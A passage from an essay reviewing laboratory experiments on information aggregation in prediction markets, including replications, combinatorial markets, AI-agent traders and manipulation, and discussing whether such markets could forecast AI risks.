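
The replication was much larger. If the claim were true and the effect as large as the original result implied, the chance of missing it would be about one in 10,000. The reader's probability therefore falls to

(0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.002,

or 0.2%. Even a reader who started out 99% sure would end up at about 16%.

This calculation depends on the assumed size of the effect, which comes from five markets. Suppose the true advantage of the rational expectations model were smaller, so that the original study had only a 20% chance of detecting it and the replication 60%. A reader who started at 50% would then move to 80% after the first study and 63% after the second. So 0.2% is too precise to take literally, but the replication data make even a small effect hard to defend, since average prices were closer to the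 rival model's predictions. The published article, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2023), reports that the attempt "largely fails" and that the resulting probability is very low.

### Combining the two features that seemed to help

Series B had a contract for each state but different payoffs for different traders, while Series C had the same payoffs for everyone but only one contract. Nobody had used the same procedures to run a market with both a contract for each state and the same payoffs for everyone, a combination Corgnet and colleagues called Series D. They noticed that most prediction markets in use have both features. For example, a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins pays the same to whoever holds it, and the exchange usually lists a contract for each candidate.

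| Series | Contracts | Payoffs | Plott and Sunder | Corgnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | Differ between traders | Failed | Not rerun |
| B | One for each state | Differ between traders | Succeeded | Failed |
| C | One | Same for everyone | Succeeded | Failed |
| D | One for each state | Same for everyone | Not run | Succeeded |

They ran eight sessions with twelve new students in each, using two sets of payoffs based on the old Series C markets. In every session, prices at the end were closer to the rational expectations prediction than to either rival prediction.

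The combination might help because traders, though they still have to infer what others know, have fewer ways to get it wrong. In both Series B and Series D, an offer to sell the Y contract strongly suggests that the seller has ruled out Y. But in Series B a low offer could also come from someone for whom Y simply pays less, and Series D removes that possibility.

The remaining errors varied widely in size. The average gap between prices and the rational expectations prediction was 0.4 francs in one session and 108 francs in another, only a little better than the prior information model's 127. Prices could also be accurate for the true state and wrong for the others. In the twelfth period of one set of sessions, the state was Z. The Z contract traded at an average of 510 francs against a true value of 525, which implies a probability of 97%. The X contract, which paid 125 francs only in state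 X, was worthless but traded at an average of 63, implying about 50%. These averages include early trades, when people were still learning what the others knew. Even so, an analyst who wanted probabilities for all three states would have had to decide how to handle a set that added up to well over 100%.

The statistical case for the rational expectations model is strong on price gaps but weaker on likelihood. When Corgnet and colleagues used a likelihood measure, the model clearly beat the maximin model but did not significantly beat the prior information model. They also point out that someone who had read only Plott and Sunder would have been as confident about Series B and C as Corgnet and colleagues now are about Series D from their own data. They therefore ask for caution until someone else has replicated the Series D result.

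An experiment published slightly earlier, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's *Information Aggregation in Arrow-Debreu Markets* (2019), offers some support. It used contingent claims with the same payoffs for everyone, but gave traders a much harder puzzle. Twelve traders were divided into three groups of four, and each group was secretly labelled X or O at random. Traders could see the labels of the other two groups but not their own. Each of the four contracts paid out for a different number of X groups, from zero to three.

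If all three groups are X, every trader sees two Xs and concludes that the answer is two or three, with equal probability. They all value those two contracts equally, so no bid or offer gives them a reason to change their minds. To learn more, they have to consider what would have happened if only two groups had been X. Eight of the twelve traders would have seen one X and one O, thought that the answer might be one, and bid for that contract. If nobody bids for it, the answer must be three.

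Choo and colleagues ran seven sessions of ten rounds each. In the early rounds they found little evidence that traders had pooled their information. Once traders had experience, prices converged on the correct answer about as well in this puzzle as when traders held different beliefs. After each round, the experimenters asked everyone to guess the number of X groups, for a reward or a penalty. Most traders could not identify the number, even when the price was right. Choo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a few sophisticated traders can set the price while the others remain uninformed. If so, a survey of the same people after trading would have missed most of the information in the price.

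### How much private information reaches the price

The comparisons so far show which of several models fits best, but they give only a rough idea of how much information prices contain. A market whose prices reflected 70% of what its traders knew and one whose prices reflected 30% might both count as failures. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated the share directly from many earlier laboratory markets in which the experimenters had recorded exactly what each trader knew.

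The coin example illustrates such an estimate, though it simplifies their statistical model. Suppose that a contract pays $1 if the coin is type Y, the two types are equally likely, and three traders have separately seen HHTT. If the price reflected none of this evidence, it would be 0.50. If it reflected all of it, the odds on Y would be 11.4 to 1 and the price would be 0.92. If each piece of evidence counted for half its proper weight, the odds would be the square root of 11.4, about 3.4 to 1, and the price would be 0.77. An analyst can compare actual prices with the signals and estimate the weight that fits best. If some evidence is public, such as a flip that everyone sees, the analyst can estimate a separate weight for it.

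Page and Siemroth found that prices contained nearly all the public information but less than half of the private information. Their results are consistent with semi-strong efficiency, in which prices reflect all public information, but far from strong-form efficiency, in which prices also reflect what only some traders know.

Page and Siemroth's figures are a problem for anyone who wants to run a market on AI risk. An organiser could collect the public evidence without a market, so the main reason to pay for one would be to learn what only a few people have seen. Their figures suggest that the price would mostly reflect the public evidence. It would also tend to move too little whenever the private evidence all pointed the same way.

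A recent estimate for actual financial markets points in a similar direction. Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, derived a formula for the share of investors' scattered information that prices convey, and applied it using results from research on price-dividend ratios. He found that a single typical investor's information is much more informative than the price. This evidence is less direct than a laboratory result, because Bond has to infer what investors know from market data, whereas an experimenter sees every signal.

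The starkest failure comes from a design that resembles an ordinary prediction market. In *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) had eight students at the National University of Singapore trade a contract that paid one dollar or nothing, depending on a coin toss that they watched without seeing the result. The experimenters then drew eight chips from an urn. If the contract was going to pay, two thirds of the chips in the urn were red and the rest black; otherwise the proportions were reversed. Each red chip drawn doubles the odds that the contract will pay, and each black chip halves them. With five red and three black, for example, the odds are 4 to 1 and the contract is worth 80 cents.

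In the hardest version, the chips came out one at a time, and only one trader saw each. Prices had zero correlation with the value of the contract given all the chips drawn so far. They weren't volatile, and in many sessions trading quickly settled on a single price and hardly moved from it. When a new contract began with a new coin toss, the old price often carried over. Shachat and Srinivasan call these episodes informational price cascades.

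Insiders took part in one of the first two trades after seeing their chip 44% of the time, though in about 30% of cases they did not trade in that period at all. Some adjusted their holdings in the right direction and earned more by doing so. But enough other traders were willing to deal at the customary price that an insider could buy or sell without shifting it. Insiders could do this because the market was a double auction. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, any purchase moves the price, although a later trader could move it back.

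Prices began to reflect some of the information when Shachat and Srinivasan showed each chip to four of the eight traders instead of one. Releasing all the chips at once, early in trading, also helped, and helped more when four traders saw each one. Apparently it helps when several people know the same thing, compete to use it, and have time to do so. Private evidence about AI risk often meets neither condition, because it reaches one person or team at a time, over months, when traders are already used to a particular price level.

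This result also limits what one can conclude from Series D. Shachat and Srinivasan's contract had the same value for everyone, and it paid in exactly one of two states, so a trader could bet on either state by buying or selling it, as long as they had contracts left to sell. It therefore shared most of the features that seemed to make Series D work, but its traders had less conclusive evidence. Each chip only shifted the odds, and nobody could be sure of the answer even after seeing all eight, whereas in Series D every signal ruled out a state for certain and two different signals settled the question.

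### Students and experts

Almost all the people in these experiments were students, so it is reasonable to ask whether specialists would have done better. Corgnet and colleagues give the difference in participants as a possible reason for the failed replication. They copied nearly everything else about the original study, but undergraduates at Chapman may differ in relevant ways from students at Caltech or a leading business school. They cite an earlier experiment by Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter, in which prices came closer to the rational expectations prediction when traders had done better on a cognitive reflection test. The test uses short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to measure whether people check their first thought, and traders need much the same habit to draw the inference from a missing bid.

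But the Series D traders came from the same pool of Chapman students, and they mostly found the right price, so the average student there can evidently do the same in a simple enough market. Choo and colleagues also note that market experiments have tended to give similar results with students and with business people. And if a few good traders are enough to set the price, as their results suggest, the average participant's ability may matter less than whether those few have the money and time to act on what they work out.

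Defenders of prediction markets can add that the markets in actual use have contracts like those in Series D, the design that succeeded. A market on a question such as "Will criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital network by 2028?" can pay the same dollar to everyone and can easily list a contract for each answer. The information in Series D is harder to match. Its traders knew the exact odds of each state before trading and knew what kinds of signal the others might have. Someone trading on an AI risk would know neither, and their evidence would look more like Shachat and Srinivasan's chips than like a note saying that the state is not Y.

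Experts in AI security also aren't necessarily expert traders. The new traders in Ahmedabad, and those in Choo and colleagues' experiment, needed several rounds before their prices were any good, and after every round they learned the true state and could see what they had misread. The Ahmedabad group got this feedback fourteen times in a single market. Someone trading on whether AI will shut down a hospital network within two years might wait the full two years to get it once.

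## Experiments with complex information

Few questions about AI risk are as simple as the one in Series D, the design that worked for Corgnet and colleagues. Experimenters have complicated the problem in several ways, and markets perform much better with some of these complications than with others.

### Many linked events

A market with one contract per event gives traders no good way to use what they know about how events are connected. In the hospital example, a trader may know that the hospital is far more likely to close if a certain ransomware gang gets a new AI model, but have no idea whether the gang will get it. If the market offers only separate contracts on the closure and the gang's access, the trader can't tell whether either price is wrong and so has no reason to trade.

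In a combinatorial market, people can bet on any combination of events, including one event on condition that another occurs. Hanson's market scoring rule extends to such bets because the market maker can hold a probability for every combination and let traders move any of them. Suppose the market gives the gang a 20% chance of getting the model, and gives the hospital a 10% chance of closing if the gang gets it and a 5% chance if not, which makes 6% overall. The trader raises the 10% to 30%. With b = 100, the trader gains 100 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) = 109.9 if the gang gets the model and the hospital closes, loses 25.1 if the gang gets the model and the hospital stays open, and neither gains nor loses if the gang never gets the model. The gang's chance of getting the model stays at 20%, but the hospital's overall chance of closing rises to 10%, although nobody has traded on closure directly.

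John Ledyard, Hanson and Takashi Ishikida tested such markets in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009). In the smaller setting, three people traded on three yes-or-no events, which have eight possible combinations of outcomes. In the larger one, six people traded on eight events, which have 256. Participants held different evidence, and only some of the events were related.

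The experimenters compared three kinds of market: an ordinary double auction with a contract for each event, a call market that collected orders on any combination of events and cleared them all at once, and a market maker that applied Hanson's scoring rule to all the combinations. To see whether trading added anything, they also had isolated individuals report probabilities under a scoring rule and combined those reports in two ways. Ledyard measured accuracy with the Kullback–Leibler distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge.

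Hanson's market maker beat the older market designs in the eight-event setting, where those designs had the most difficulty. As Hanson had argued, traders in an ordinary market must agree on which of an astronomical number of possible contracts to trade, and when to trade, because people with newer information can exploit an offer left open for a long time. A call market solves the timing problem and can search for compatible sets of offers, but it still needs enough people to make them. Hanson's market maker, which uses a scoring rule, avoids these problems. This advantage matters less with a single simple question, and Healy and colleagues later found the double auction more accurate in such a setting.

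The eight-event market was demanding for its traders because its 256 combinations amount to 255 separate probabilities, more than 40 per participant. Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, summarise Ledyard's view that markets tend to work well when many potential traders hold scattered information and are good at updating on new evidence. He warned that prices may not be useful when one or two people hold most of the information, as is largely true of some questions about unreleased AI models.

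Larger problems run into limits on computing. Hanson's *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* reports that these markets are easy to build for up to millions of probabilities, but twenty yes-or-no events already have just over a million combinations. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describe a way to go further by using a Bayes net, a diagram that records which events directly affect which others. If each of 100 events depended directly on at most two others, 400 numbers would be enough to describe them all, whereas a full list of combinations would have about 10³⁰ entries. Their market DAGGRE, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded, covered about 100 claims about foreign events at a time between 2011 and 2013, with around 300 users a month. However, traders can use their knowledge that two events are connected only if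 the diagram has a link between them.

### Several assets, and evidence that leaves doubt

In 1991 John O'Brien and Sanjay Srivastava published experiments on markets in which several stocks traded over several periods. They found that how well prices revealed the traders' information depended on the market's complexity, including the number of stocks and periods. Common statistical tests of market efficiency did not reliably detect when prices failed to reveal that information. Plott and Sunder had run into the same problem in Series A.

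In a study from the same year, Russell Lundholm found that markets were less efficient when the traders' pooled evidence left the true state uncertain than when it identified it.

The coloured chips in Shachat and Srinivasan's experiment suggest one reason. Suppose the price is 0.80 and a trader has just seen a red chip. If the price already reflects that chip, 0.80 may be right. If it doesn't, the odds should double from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the price should be 0.89. The trader can't tell which is the case from the price alone. In Series D, by contrast, a trader who has ruled out Y and sees Y selling at a high price knows at once that the price is wrong.

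### Unknown odds

Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis developed the theory of traders who cannot put exact odds on an event and tested it on people. Their participants traded in a prediction market that had some chance of closing after each round. According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), the results agreed with the theory. Separable contracts could fail to pool information when participants disliked vague odds, and the opening price could affect how much of their information the final price reflected. Strongly separable contracts, whose exact value somebody always knows, overcame the problem.

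The effect of the opening price is the more worrying result for novel risks. A market on a new kind of AI accident that opens at 1% might stay close to 1% because nobody is confident enough to move it. A sponsor could check for this by running two copies of the market with different opening prices. If they end far apart, at least one final price reflects its opening price more than the traders' evidence. The check roughly doubles the subsidy and splits the same few traders between two markets.

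### Reasoning about what others know

In theory, a separable contract lets traders work out one another's signals, however many steps of inference this takes. Chen and Kwasnica, in *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, tested how well people do this. They ran eleven sessions at Pennsylvania State University, each with five students. A computer gave each student a clue, G or B, with equal probability. In five sessions, the contract paid 150 experimental dollars if most of the clues were G, and 50 otherwise. In the other six, it paid 150 if the number of Gs was odd, and 50 if it was even. In each round, every student submitted a bid, and the price was the average of the bids.

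In the majority sessions, a student with a G should value the contract at 118.75 and a student with a B at 81.25. Students can work out the number of Gs from the average of five such bids, so everyone should know the true value by the second round. In the odd-or-even sessions, a single clue is useless, so every bid should be 100 and the price should stay there, as it does for Ann and Ben when each sees one random bit.

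Prices were closer to the true value in the majority sessions. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028) but smaller than the theory predicts. The average error was about 41 in the majority sessions and 52 in the others, while a price that stayed at 100 would always have been off by 50. These averages include the first round, when some error is unavoidable, but a group that reasoned correctly from the second round on would have had an average error of about 23 at most. The students learned something from the prices, but much less than they could have.

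Galanis tested longer chains of inference, with language models in place of people. Three AI agents took turns to trade with a market scoring rule for three, six or nine rounds. The market's question was whether a company's quarterly profits would exceed one million, and the answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country were high enough. Each fact was equally likely to be yes or no. The agents knew the rules and knew which facts each of the others could see. Galanis built four versions of the problem:

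| Version | What each agent sees | The contract pays if | True facts | Correct price after each agent's first turn | Median probability on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
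| Very hard | The other two agents' facts | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

In the easy version, the first agent sees a yes and moves the price to 0.75. A no would have moved it to 0.25, so the second agent can infer that the first fact is a yes. The second agent also has a yes, and with two the contract is certain to pay.

The very hard version has the same structure as a well-known puzzle in which people can see the colour of everyone's hat except their own. The first agent sees two yeses and doesn't know whether the remaining fact makes three, so the right price is 0.50. If the first agent had seen two noes, the price would have gone to zero, so everyone now knows that at least one of those two facts is a yes. The second agent also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.50. If the third fact had been a no, the second agent could have worked out the answer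 from the first agent's price and would have moved the price to zero or one. Because the price did not move, the third agent can infer that the third fact is a yes. All three are therefore yes, and the contract is worthless. The third agent's inference is valid only if the second agent reasoned correctly about the first.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with twelve teams built from eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The contracts were separable in all four versions, so theory predicts that the price will reach the truth in each. The last column of the table shows that in the very hard version, the typical market's final price was no more accurate than a coin toss. Some markets ended with prices that gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

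In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most capable models at the time. A market counted as successful if its final price was within 0.1 of the true value.

| Version | Successful markets, four smartest January teams | Successful markets, April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
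| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models did better in every version except the very hard one, where they made a different kind of error. Across the January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer and 37.6% ended close to 0.50. For the April teams, these figures were 10.4% and 66.0%. A price of 0.50 gives a reader no information, but it is much less harmful than a confident mistake. Most of the change between the two waves came from the models' general ability. It was already visible in January, when the four smartest teams ended close to the wrong answer in 9.0% of markets.

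Even the successes in the hard version may reflect a habit of buying rather than reasoning. The weaker teams' prices tended to drift up to about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard versions, although the correct price was 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Each version used the same three facts every time, so buying always moved the price toward the correct answer in the hard version.

Galanis also tested several changes that a market organiser might hope would help. Longer trading and instructions to plan ahead had no detectable effect. Giving the agents a summary of the results of earlier markets, tested in a further 1,728 markets, also had no detectable effect. The opening price made no difference on average, but in the very hard version the worst markets were worse when they had opened closer to the truth. This is hard to explain if the agents understood what they were doing.

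### What AI traders can show about people

Galanis notes that the agents began to fail at roughly the point where people do in other experiments. Kneeland's 2015 study used games in which players have to reason about how other players reason about others. In that study, 93% of people reached the first level, which requires only that they act sensibly on their own beliefs, but only 44% reached the third level and 22% the fourth. In Weber's 2001 experiment with a version of the hat puzzle, almost everyone solved the simplest case, and performance fell as the puzzle required more steps of reasoning. Most studies of this kind conclude that people typically manage one or two steps.

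But no people traded in Galanis's markets, and similar scores can have different causes. When Galanis asked the models separately to describe the hat puzzle, their descriptions were fairly accurate, yet none of them seems to have identified it in the market. Their public comments also revealed more of their private information in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible market lengths given in their instructions, even when the market had further rounds to run. Human experts would not necessarily make the same mistake.

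People may also do better than two steps of reasoning would suggest once they have practised in a market. In Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's labelling puzzle, which also required traders to learn from missing bids, prices became correct after several rounds. Those students could learn from earlier rounds, whereas Galanis's agents had no memory of earlier markets, and a written summary teaches less than making the mistake oneself.

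Experiments with AI agents are most useful for finding designs worth testing on people. Galanis covered 144 combinations of design choices, which would be very expensive with human traders. The results would also apply directly to any market where AI agents do much of the trading. This is starting to happen in finance, where the retail broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts.

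### Scientific evidence spread among traders

Some knowledge about AI risk takes the form of research results, which are harder to convey through a price than the colour of a chip. In *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, Johan Almenberg and co-authors had people trade on a small simulated research problem, the order in which three genes activate one another. Osipov and Osipov (2026) report in *Collective Intelligence in Science* that when traders could learn about one another's evidence only through prices, they failed to pool it in half the cases, even though everyone knew what kinds of evidence the others might have. When the experimenters made all the evidence public, either at once or gradually, the final price matched the correct probability in every case. The traders could evidently interpret the evidence but had trouble inferring it from other people's trades.

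Osipov and Osipov argue that real research is harder still, because scientists often don't know what kinds of evidence their colleagues have. In their example, a hypothesis H has two rivals, A and B, and each of the three starts with a probability of one third. One expert has ruled out A and another has ruled out B, so between them they have proved H. In an iterated poll, these two experts each give H a probability of 0.5, and everyone else gives it one third.

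The result of the next round depends on what the experts assume about one another. If each assumes that the other has ruled out something different, both conclude that H is certain. If they assume they have both seen the same evidence, they stay at 0.5. If they think any amount of overlap is equally likely, they average over the possibilities. The probability of H is one third divided by (1 − x), where x is the total probability of everything they have ruled out between them. Its average over all values of x from one third to two thirds is ln 2, or about 0.69. The same evidence can therefore lead to a consensus of 0.5, 0.69 or 1, and an organiser who sees 0.69 cannot tell that the experts could have proved H.

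Osipov and Osipov propose a market with a chat, in which participants trade with play money that they can later exchange for real rewards. Nobody has to establish whether H is true, because a random draw decides the payout. If the final price is 0.80, contracts on H pay out with a probability of 80%, so a contract is worth the final price on average. Someone who has evidence for H can buy at 0.50, publish the evidence in the chat, and gain an average of 0.30 per contract if it raises the final price to 0.80. In an ordinary market, a trader who holds a contract until the question resolves gains nothing by persuading others. Osipov and Osipov show that their market has an equilibrium in which participants publish what they know and trade as if the truth would decide the payout. The organiser would then get the participants' arguments as well as a probability.

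Participants could profit equally from false evidence that others believe, because nobody will later check the price against the facts. The proposal therefore depends on participants being able to verify what appears in the chat, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a report of what an unreleased model did in a private test. A comment box alone is probably not enough. Half of Galanis's design combinations allowed the agents to post public comments, and these had no detectable effect on accuracy. The agents' public comments averaged 40 words and their private notes 83.5, and they became less open about their signals in the harder versions. But a comment in Galanis's markets could only help competitors, whereas the chat in the Osipovs' market would reward disclosure, so the result is weak evidence about their design.

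Evidence also suggests that scientists are not always short of facts. A program's code determines whether it contains an exploitable flaw, but the flaw can still be hard to find. Meloso and co-authors studied a similar problem, the knapsack problem, in which participants try to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Participants worked either for prizes or in a market, where prices were informative but noisy. Meloso and co-authors argue that the usual model, in which traders gradually update their probabilities, makes little sense for such a problem, and their data did not fit it. Because the market and the prizes worked equally well, a market might do no harm as a way to reward people for finding flaws in AI systems, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would do better than a simple prize.

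### Trading split across separate markets

In all the experiments so far, the informed traders shared one market. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, divided them between two, so that neither market had enough information to identify the true state. They recruited 216 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in 18 groups. The true state was X, Y or Z, and both markets had a contract for each one, worth 20 points if its state was true. Four traders in the left market knew one state that had not occurred, and four in the right market knew the other. Neither side could see the other's prices. Only intermediaries, who had no private signal but could trade in both markets, linked the two.

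An intermediary can find the true state by checking which contract is cheap in each market. If the state is Y, traders on the left know that X is worthless and sell it for very little, and traders on the right do the same with Z. The intermediary can then conclude that the state is Y and buy the Y contract in both markets. Traders on each side can infer the state from the rising price of Y.

This worked from the start in the nine groups with six intermediaries. In the nine groups with only two, prices in the first six rounds were no closer to the correct values than to the values traders would set using only their own signals. From the seventh round on, these groups did about as well as the others. In the early rounds, the price error took about 140 seconds of a 180-second round to halve with two intermediaries, compared with 45 seconds with six. In the later rounds the figures were 70 and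 48 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

After each round, the students could bet on which state was true. With two intermediaries, the intermediaries, who had started with no information, raised their share of correct guesses from 85% in the early rounds to 95% in the later ones, while the share for traders with private signals rose from 74% to 84%. In the later rounds, the intermediaries also earned about 5 points more per round than the others, on total earnings of roughly 320. With six intermediaries, competition removed this advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the groups with two intermediaries were also smaller and made only 13 trades per round instead of 22. Part of the early difficulty may have come from thin trading.

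The students had several advantages. Every signal ruled out a state for certain, and before the main experiment everyone had five practice rounds in which they could see and trade all six contracts. The intermediaries also knew exactly which prices in the two markets were relevant to each other, which traders in real markets often have to work out for themselves.

### The forms that AI risk questions take

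A question such as whether criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital network by 2028 has three of these complications. It depends on linked events, no amount of pooled evidence would settle it in advance, and there is no record of past cases for estimating the odds. Nobody has run a laboratory market that combined all three, and there is little reason to expect them to cancel out.

The long chains of reasoning in Galanis's hardest version are probably less common, since most evidence about an attack moves the probability in the same direction whatever the other traders know. Interpreting inactivity will be the more common problem. The third agent in the hat puzzle could learn from a missing trade because everyone was free to trade. If an AI company keeps its employees out of the market, the other traders learn almost nothing from the absence of a purchase.

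Such rules also divide people into separate groups, like the left and right markets in Shanghai. Each company's staff would know about their own models and could at best trade or answer questions internally. The closest equivalent to an intermediary would be someone who sees several companies' results, such as a government evaluator. There may be only a few such people, and many would be under the same disclosure restrictions as the staff.

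An organiser can avoid some of these difficulties by asking narrower questions, such as whether a publicly released model will pass a particular hacking test by next June. That question has only two possible answers and a clear resolution, and similar ones come up often enough for traders to learn from their mistakes. But someone then has to combine the answers into an estimate of the larger risk, which requires knowing how the events are connected. The eight-event experiments suggest that a small group can help with that step if a market maker lets each person bet on the connections they know about.

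## Experiments with few traders, costly information and manipulation

Any market on an AI risk is likely to be thin, because few people hold evidence worth trading on and casual bettors can bet on elections and football instead. In a thin double auction, an informed trader may find no counterparty, and the last recorded price may be weeks old. Hanson's market maker accepts every trade, including mistaken ones, so a wrong price lasts until another trader notices it and bets against it.

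In the coin example, suppose the second person sees HTT but remembers it as HHT. The price then ends at 0.358 instead of the benchmark of 0.317, because the third person can't tell the mistake from real evidence. Even traders who recognise an error may not remove all of it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, simulated an automated market with eleven traders whose beliefs were fixed and widely spread. When an outsider pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.55, the traders moved it only about 40% of the way back, because they disliked risk and had limited money. With 61 traders, the price returned faster and further.

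Thin markets also make it profitable to hide information. Suppose a market maker has b = 100 and a price of 0.50, and a trader knows that the contract will pay. Buying until the price is almost 1 earns 69.3. The trader could instead first bet against the event, pushing the price down to 0.30. If a less informed trader treats this bet as evidence and moves the price to 0.20, the first trader can then buy until the price is almost 1. That earns 160.9, less the 51.1 lost on the opening bet, for a profit of about 110. The strategy fails if a second trader also knows the truth, because that trader can take the price to 1 straight after the false bet and leave the first with only the loss. Ostrovsky's theorem implies that, for a separable contract, the price will be right by the close of trading despite such strategies. On a question that stays open for two years, prices could still be misleading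 for many months.

### How many traders know something

If competition among informed people matters this much, prices should become more accurate as more traders hold evidence. *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2008) varied the number of informed traders. In each session, twelve students at Maastricht University traded a contract that paid 125, 375 or 525 units, the same values as in one of Plott and Sunder's Ahmedabad markets. In some sessions, six students learned one value that the contract did not have and the other six learned nothing. In others, all twelve received such a clue. In a third group, four students learned the exact value and eight learned nothing. The table shows the average last price over six sessions of each kind.

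| True value | Six with a clue, six with nothing | Twelve with a clue | Four who know the value, eight with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 346 | 311 | 213 |
| 375 | 384 | 386 | 384 |
| 525 | 423 | 469 | 512 |

Doubling the number of students with a clue made prices more accurate when the true value was 525, but the improvement at 125 was not statistically significant. Four people who knew the true value improved prices much more than twelve who each had partial information. The accurate prices at 375 are weak evidence that the market pooled information, since the contract's expected value was already 342 without any clues.

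Even with four fully informed traders, the price stayed far too high when the contract was worth 125. Veiga and Vorsatz suggest this may be because they banned short selling (selling contracts one doesn't own). The four informed students held 16 of the 48 contracts and, once they had sold those, could not push the price down any further. A market on an AI accident with the same rule would tend to overstate the risk, because people who thought the accident unlikely would run out of contracts to sell. Hanson's market maker avoids this by letting traders buy contracts that pay if the event doesn't happen.

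Evidence from actual prediction markets also suggests that the number of informed traders matters more than the total number of traders. In a 2024 study that Galanis describes, Bossaerts and co-authors used trading behaviour alone to identify the informed traders in markets that used Hanson's logarithmic rule. These traders were a small minority, and only they earned the profits that an informed trader should earn under the rule. Markets with some informed traders forecast better than markets without any.

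### When traders have to pay for evidence

Experimenters usually give traders private signals for free. On an AI risk question, someone has to produce the evidence, perhaps by spending weeks testing how well a model can attack a copy of a hospital's network.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices reflected everything traders knew, nobody would pay for evidence, because anyone could get its benefit for free by looking at the price. Prices would then have no evidence to reflect, so they have to stay inaccurate enough to repay the people who do the research.

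Corgnet, Deck, DeSantis and Porter (2017), in *Information (Non)Aggregation in Markets with Costly Signal Acquisition*, tested this with six versions of a laboratory market in which traders could buy clues about an asset's value. They concluded that markets fail to pool information when it is costly. According to the extracts in Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments*, the 240 participants bought more clues when clues were cheaper or more precise, and fewer when they could see others buying. Prices came closer to the true value as traders bought more clues. But even in the sessions with the most information, prices stayed fairly flat, and when the true value was the highest or lowest possible, they remained far from it.

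The prices still contained some information. Corgnet's group found that a single average price might mean little, but small departures from the usual level revealed a good deal about what the traders knew. An analyst who has watched a hundred similar markets could learn to treat a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 as strong evidence, but the sponsor of a first market on a new kind of AI accident has no such record.

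Traders who bought clues made more from trading but ended up poorer, because the extra profits did not cover the cost of the clues. Purchases fell only a little with experience. Traders got more from their clues if they bought when others held back, or if they scored well on tests of cognitive reflection or of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people are thinking. Men bought more clues than women and made more from trading, but men's and women's total profits were about the same.

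Page and Siemroth (2017), in *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, also found that traders buy too much information, lose money on it and do not improve over time. The heaviest buyers tended to start with more money, be less averse to risk, have less experience of financial markets and already hold some inconclusive evidence. Page and Siemroth drew a more optimistic conclusion than Corgnet's group. More purchases brought prices closer to the true value, so they suggest that overspending may help to explain why prediction markets forecast well.

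In both experiments, extra research improved prices, and traders paid for it themselves. It is less clear that specialists would do the same. A student who buys too many clues loses a few dollars in an afternoon, but an AI security engineer who does too much research loses weeks of work and would probably notice the loss. Page and Siemroth's finding that people with financial experience buy less information also suggests that specialists would be less willing to pay for research.

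Talking may further weaken traders' incentive to buy information. In *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices*, Halim, Riyanto and Roy (2017) let some traders share information with their neighbours in a network. Trading volume rose, but traders produced less information because they were tempted to free ride on signals their neighbours had bought. The same could happen among AI safety researchers, who are a small community and talk to each other a lot.

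A sponsor can pay for research through the market maker's subsidy, and the logarithmic rule determines how large the subsidy must be. Suppose a market on a hospital attack opens at 0.10, and a month's research shows a trader that the right figure is 0.20. Moving the price to 0.20 earns the trader 0.044 × b on average, or $4.44 if b = 100 and payments are in dollars. To make the finding worth $5,000, the sponsor would have to set b at about 113,000. The sponsor would then pay about $259,000 in total if the attack happened and the price went to 1, or about $12,000 if it didn't happen and the price fell to zero. A government or a large foundation could afford this, but it would buy only one month of one person's work on one question.

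### Attempts to move the price

People who care about a published probability may trade to change it. Rasooly and Rozzi note that American politicians used to bet on themselves to make their chances look better. In 2003 the US government cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on geopolitical events, partly because critics feared that terrorists would use trades to distract attention from their real targets. Stiglitz warned that with few participants such a market might provide "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". But the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when an attack would happen.

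In an experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a bonus that depended on the median price. According to Veiga and Vorsatz, these traders bid more, but the market was as accurate as before because the other traders offset the effect.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argued that a manipulator can even improve a market. In their model, other traders do not know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they know the average and can correct for it. If traders expect an AI company to push a risk estimate down by three points, they read the price as three points too low. The unpredictable part of the push has the same effect as trades by careless gamblers. It lets informed traders profit, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed, and the price can become more accurate on average.

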